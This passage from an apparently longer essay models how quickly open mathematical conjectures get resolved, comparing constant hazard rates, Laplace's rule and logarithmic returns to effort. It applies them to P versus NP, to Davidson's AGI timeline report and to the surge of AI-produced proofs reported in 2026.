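It is wrong to count from the beginning, as changing the starting date shows. Dating the problem to Gödel's 1956 letter, as Lipton and Regan do, raises the forecast for 2024 from 41 to 49 per cent, although a longer history of failure should not raise it. The corrected forecast is 11 per cent with either date.

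It also doesn't depend much on the exponential distribution. Hisano and Sornette's other three distributions, with the settings they published, give similar answers except in one case:

| Distribution | Solved by 2024, counted from 1971 | Solved by 2024, if still open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 41% | 11% |
| Lognormal | 42% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 42% | 21% |
| Burr type III | 68% | 9% |

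The Burr distribution gives the highest chance of a solution when counted from 1971, but the lowest for a problem still open in 2012. Under this distribution, mathematicians solve most problems early, and the ones that remain are very hard.

Arbesman and Courtland probably made the same mistake with their 18 solved problems. If half of such problems take less than 53 years and the chance of a solution is the same each year, a problem still open at the end of 2010 had a 17 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. Even that estimate is too high, because they left out unsolved problems.

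P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described it as a question that had confounded scientists for 55 years. The corrected forecast gave an 89 per cent chance that the problem would still be open at the end of 2024, and Arbesman and Courtland's gave 50 per cent, so the outcome favours the corrected forecast by less than two to one. This is only weak evidence, and scoring a forecasting method properly takes many problems.

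### Laplace's rule

A forecast can also start from a problem's age alone. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened in n attempts. For conjectures, each year counts as an attempt. Assume that a conjecture has the same chance p of a solution every year, that nobody knows p, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. The chance of n years without a solution is (1 − p)^n, so each failure makes high values of p less plausible. The average of p, weighted by this chance, is

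chance of a solution next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This is what one would get by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a solution and one without. The chance that the conjecture stays open for another k years is (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1), which gives:

| Years open so far | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 55 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 98 | 1.0% | 9% |
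| 300 | 0.3% | 3% |

With a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, every row would show a 1 per cent chance of a solution within a year and a 10 per cent chance within a decade. Laplace's rule gives higher chances for young conjectures and lower chances for very old ones, and the two methods agree at an age of about a century. For P versus NP, Laplace's rule would have given a 22 per cent chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024, twice the constant-rate figure.

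For old conjectures, the rule agrees with the Doomsday Argument. Both give a conjecture that has been open for 300 years a 75 per cent chance of staying open for another century. The rule is also a special case of Coefficient Giving's formula for problems of unknown difficulty, with v set to 1 and the chance of a solution in the first year set to one half.

The rule's main defect is that it gives a new conjecture an even chance of a proof within a year, which hardly anybody would expect. That figure also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, instead of each year, the chance rises to 92 per cent. The unit hardly matters for older conjectures. For a 20-year-old conjecture, the chance of a solution in the next year is 4.7 per cent with monthly attempts and 4.5 per cent with yearly ones.

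### A test on 206 conjectures

In 2022 Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, set up a test of Laplace's rule. Sempere took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, dated each one (approximately, where necessary), used its age to calculate its chance of being resolved, and simulated how many would be resolved in total. The constant-rate column below gives the predictions for the same number of conjectures at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year.

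| Period | Laplace's rule, 90 per cent range | Constant rate of 1 per cent, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6–16 | 2–10 |
| 5 years | 11–24 | 5–15 |
| 10 years | 23–40 | 13–27 |

This design is better than most because Sempere fixed the list and the predictions before the results came in. But three years were too short to distinguish the two models, since any total from six to ten would have fitted both. Their predicted ranges overlap much less after ten years.

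The three-year period ended in late 2025, and nobody seems to have checked the result. Two conjectures that were probably on the list have since been resolved. METR records the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Basu and Sabin report the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both came in 2026, so they count only towards the five- and ten-year forecasts. The three-year check is still worth doing because it covers the last years in which people did nearly all the work. After that, a high total could mean either that Laplace's rule was right or that AI systems had made a conservative rule look right.

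None of the roughly 84 open conjectures on Bergal's list was resolved in six years, which offers a rough substitute. If these conjectures were about as old as Sempere's, Laplace's rule would predict about eight resolutions in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000. At a constant rate of 0.6 per cent a year, the chance would be 1 in 20. The lack of resolutions therefore counts against Laplace's rule, unless Bergal's team overlooked some proofs.

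The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they treat each resolution as independent. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* that later that month, students told him an OpenAI model had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. When resolutions arrive in batches, the total for any period depends heavily on whether it includes a batch, so two hundred conjectures provide much less information than two hundred independent trials would.

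### Conjectures as a guide to AI timelines

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving also used data on how long conjectures took to prove, in this case to estimate the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

Davidson first tried Laplace's rule. AI research began as a field in 1956, and by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. Given that record, the rule puts the chance of success by 2036 at 20 per cent. But in 1956 it would have put the chance of success within ten years at 91 per cent, and Davidson concluded that its starting probability was much too high. He replaced the first-year chance of one half with a lower figure, based on how often comparable projects succeed.

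Mathematical conjectures were one of four groups that Davidson used for comparison. Bergal's half-life of 117 years gave a first-year chance of about 1 in 170. Davidson thought this group had the best data but was the least informative, because he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. For these he suggested figures from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300, with a lower bound of 1 in 3,000. His overall range was 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. Bergal had suggested only that the data might help predict solutions to theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble problems in mathematics.

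With a first-year chance of 1 in 170, based on the conjectures alone, Davidson's formula gives a 6.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2 per cent for his central estimate. But the 1 in 170 comes from a model in which the annual chance never changes, while Davidson's formula lowers it after every failure. The formula therefore gives a half-life of 169 years, not the 117 that Bergal found. Matching Bergal's half-life requires a first-year chance of 1 in 118, which raises the forecast for 2036 to about 8 per cent.

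This matters less than how one counts attempts. Davidson also measured attempts by percentage increases in the total amount of AI research instead of calendar years, so that going from 100 to 110 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 1,100. He chose percentages because nobody knows the effort AGI requires even to an order of magnitude. This is very close to assuming logarithmic returns. Since he expected the number of AI researchers to grow by 11 per cent a year, the period up to 2036 would include many attempts, which doubled the central estimate to 8 per cent. Counting increases in computing power instead gave 15 per cent. After weighting the different versions, he estimated a probability of about 8 per cent by 2036, with plausible choices giving from 1 to 18 per cent.

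The method is designed to exclude evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson listed this as a weakness that made the near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. The same omission has since begun to bias the figures downward. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, the yearly chance of AGI in his central case has fallen from 1 in 364 to about 1 in 370 since 2020, even though AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

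### Ten times the effort for ten years

Forecasting the effect of a surge in AI effort requires a hazard rate, the multiple by which effort rises, and an assumption about returns to effort. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year and AI systems raise effort on today's open problems to ten times its present level for ten years.

If returns to effort are constant, ten times the effort raises the hazard rate tenfold, to 10 per cent a year. After ten years, e^(−0.1 × 10), or 37 per cent, of the problems are still open and 63 per cent have been resolved.

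Under logarithmic returns, the surge's effect depends on the factor by which it multiplies the total of all past effort. If effort has been growing by 2 per cent a year for a long time, that total equals 50 years of work at today's level. Ten years at ten times today's level add 100 more, which triples the total to 150. In the version of logarithmic returns that produces a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent, the share of problems still open is inversely proportional to the square root of total effort. The surge therefore leaves 1/√3, or 58 per cent, of the problems open and resolves the other 42 per cent.

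With a hundred times the effort, only about one problem in 22,000 is still open after ten years if returns are constant. If returns are logarithmic, 22 per cent are still open, because total effort grows 21-fold, from 50 to 1,050.

| Years of extra effort | Tenfold, constant returns | Tenfold, logarithmic returns | Hundredfold, constant returns | Hundredfold, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
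| 1 | 10% | 9% | 63% | 42% |
| 5 | 39% | 29% | 99% | 70% |
| 10 | 63% | 42% | nearly all | 78% |

Without any surge, both assumptions give a 10 per cent chance of a proof within ten years, as long as effort keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. They also nearly agree in the first year of a tenfold surge, but by the tenth year the hazard rate is still 10 per cent under constant returns and has fallen to 3.3 per cent under logarithmic returns. A forecaster could not tell which assumption is right from a year or two of rapid AI proofs at this level of effort.

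The logarithmic forecast also depends on how quickly effort grew in the past. If the hazard rate is Bergal's 0.6 per cent and effort grew by 5.3 per cent a year, as the number of publishing authors did, all past effort equals only 19 years of work at today's level. But each doubling of that total resolves 7 or 8 per cent of the remaining problems. Tenfold effort for ten years then resolves 18 per cent of today's problems, and hundredfold effort resolves 36 per cent. Historical data on conjectures can therefore support a forecast of either 18 or 63 per cent for the same tenfold surge.

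These percentages apply to a fixed list. If there are 1,000 open problems and mathematicians pose 30 new ones a year, a hazard rate of 10 per cent would reduce the stock to about 560 in ten years, compared with 370 if they posed none. If AI systems also start to pose good problems, the stock might not shrink.

### What counts as effort

Nobody knows how to convert the work of AI systems into years of a mathematician's time. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more.

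That makes 880,000 hours of agents' work, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. But at $100 an hour, $10 million would pay for only 50 years of a mathematician's time. Suppose ten mathematicians had been working full time on the problem, and that as a group they had a 1 per cent chance of solving it each year. By hours, the agents' run was equivalent to 44 years of the group's work, which gives it a 36 per cent chance of success. By cost, it was equivalent to five years, which gives it a 5 per cent chance. Neither estimate accounts for the agents' mathematical ability or how much they duplicated each other's work.

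Past effort is just as hard to convert. The logarithmic forecast counts the work of earlier mathematicians as if the AI systems had already done it and failed. That makes sense if people and AI systems find the same problems hard. If they don't, a century of human failure is much weaker evidence of what an AI system can do. Suppose past effort is worth only 5 years at today's level to the new kind of researcher, instead of 50. Ten years of a tenfold surge then raise the total from 5 to 105, a factor of 21, and resolve 78 per cent of the problems instead of 42 per cent. Half of all the problems are resolved in the first 18 months.

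Such an early burst looks much like 2026. But it would also occur if AI systems could solve some problems easily and others not at all, as in the apple-picking model, and the forecasts for later years would then be very different. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a hypothetical AI system that could prove or disprove in a couple of hours anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years. Even with such a system, progress on open problems would likely be widespread but highly variable, according to the essay, since some may be just out of reach for people today and others impossible.

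If an AI model can solve a fifth of the open problems and none of the rest, raising effort a hundredfold instead of tenfold makes no difference. The model solves its fifth, people settle about 10 per cent of the others in ten years, and the total is 28 per cent. If a better model arrives every year and can solve a fifth of whatever is left, the total after ten years is about 90 per cent. In this case a forecaster needs to know how quickly models improve, which historical hazard rates don't measure.

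### Forecasts by mathematicians

Mathematicians who follow AI closely have not forecast its progress reliably either. In March 2025 Daniel Litt gave AI only a 25 per cent chance of being able to write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030, and bet a colleague that it would not. A year later he expected to lose the bet (New Scientist, 2026).

Other forecasts have been too high. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August 2026 that about 99 per cent of current questions would have solutions by the end of the year, though people would understand few of them. Resolving 99 per cent of a fixed list in under five months requires a hazard rate more than a thousand times the historical 1 per cent a year. Under the logarithmic returns in the table, total effort would have to rise 10,000-fold, which would take about 5,000 years even at a hundred times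 today's rate of effort. By early December, the share of questions publicly known to be solved was far below 99 per cent. OpenAI's model had fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems in its October collection, and several Millennium Prize Problems were still open.

However, the public record may be incomplete. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back important results in cryptography. Much of modern encryption depends on certain problems being hard to solve, so a company that found a fast general method for solving them might not publish it. A problem that looks open could then already be solved, and anyone scoring forecasts against published proofs would count it as unsolved.

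Recent results on related questions have also changed expectations for P versus NP. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, asked whether AI would soon prove that P and NP differ. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about VP versus VNP, a related algebraic problem that many computer scientists had thought was well out of reach. Two days later, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

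Neither simple rule takes account of such news. A constant hazard rate gives P versus NP a 10 per cent chance of being solved in the next ten years, and Laplace's rule gives 15 per cent, the same as if VP versus VNP were still open. Aaronson knows the subject well enough to judge whether the new methods might extend to the harder problem, but he gave no date or probability. If "not far" means an even chance within five years, the hazard rate is now about 14 per cent a year, fourteen times the past rate for famous conjectures.
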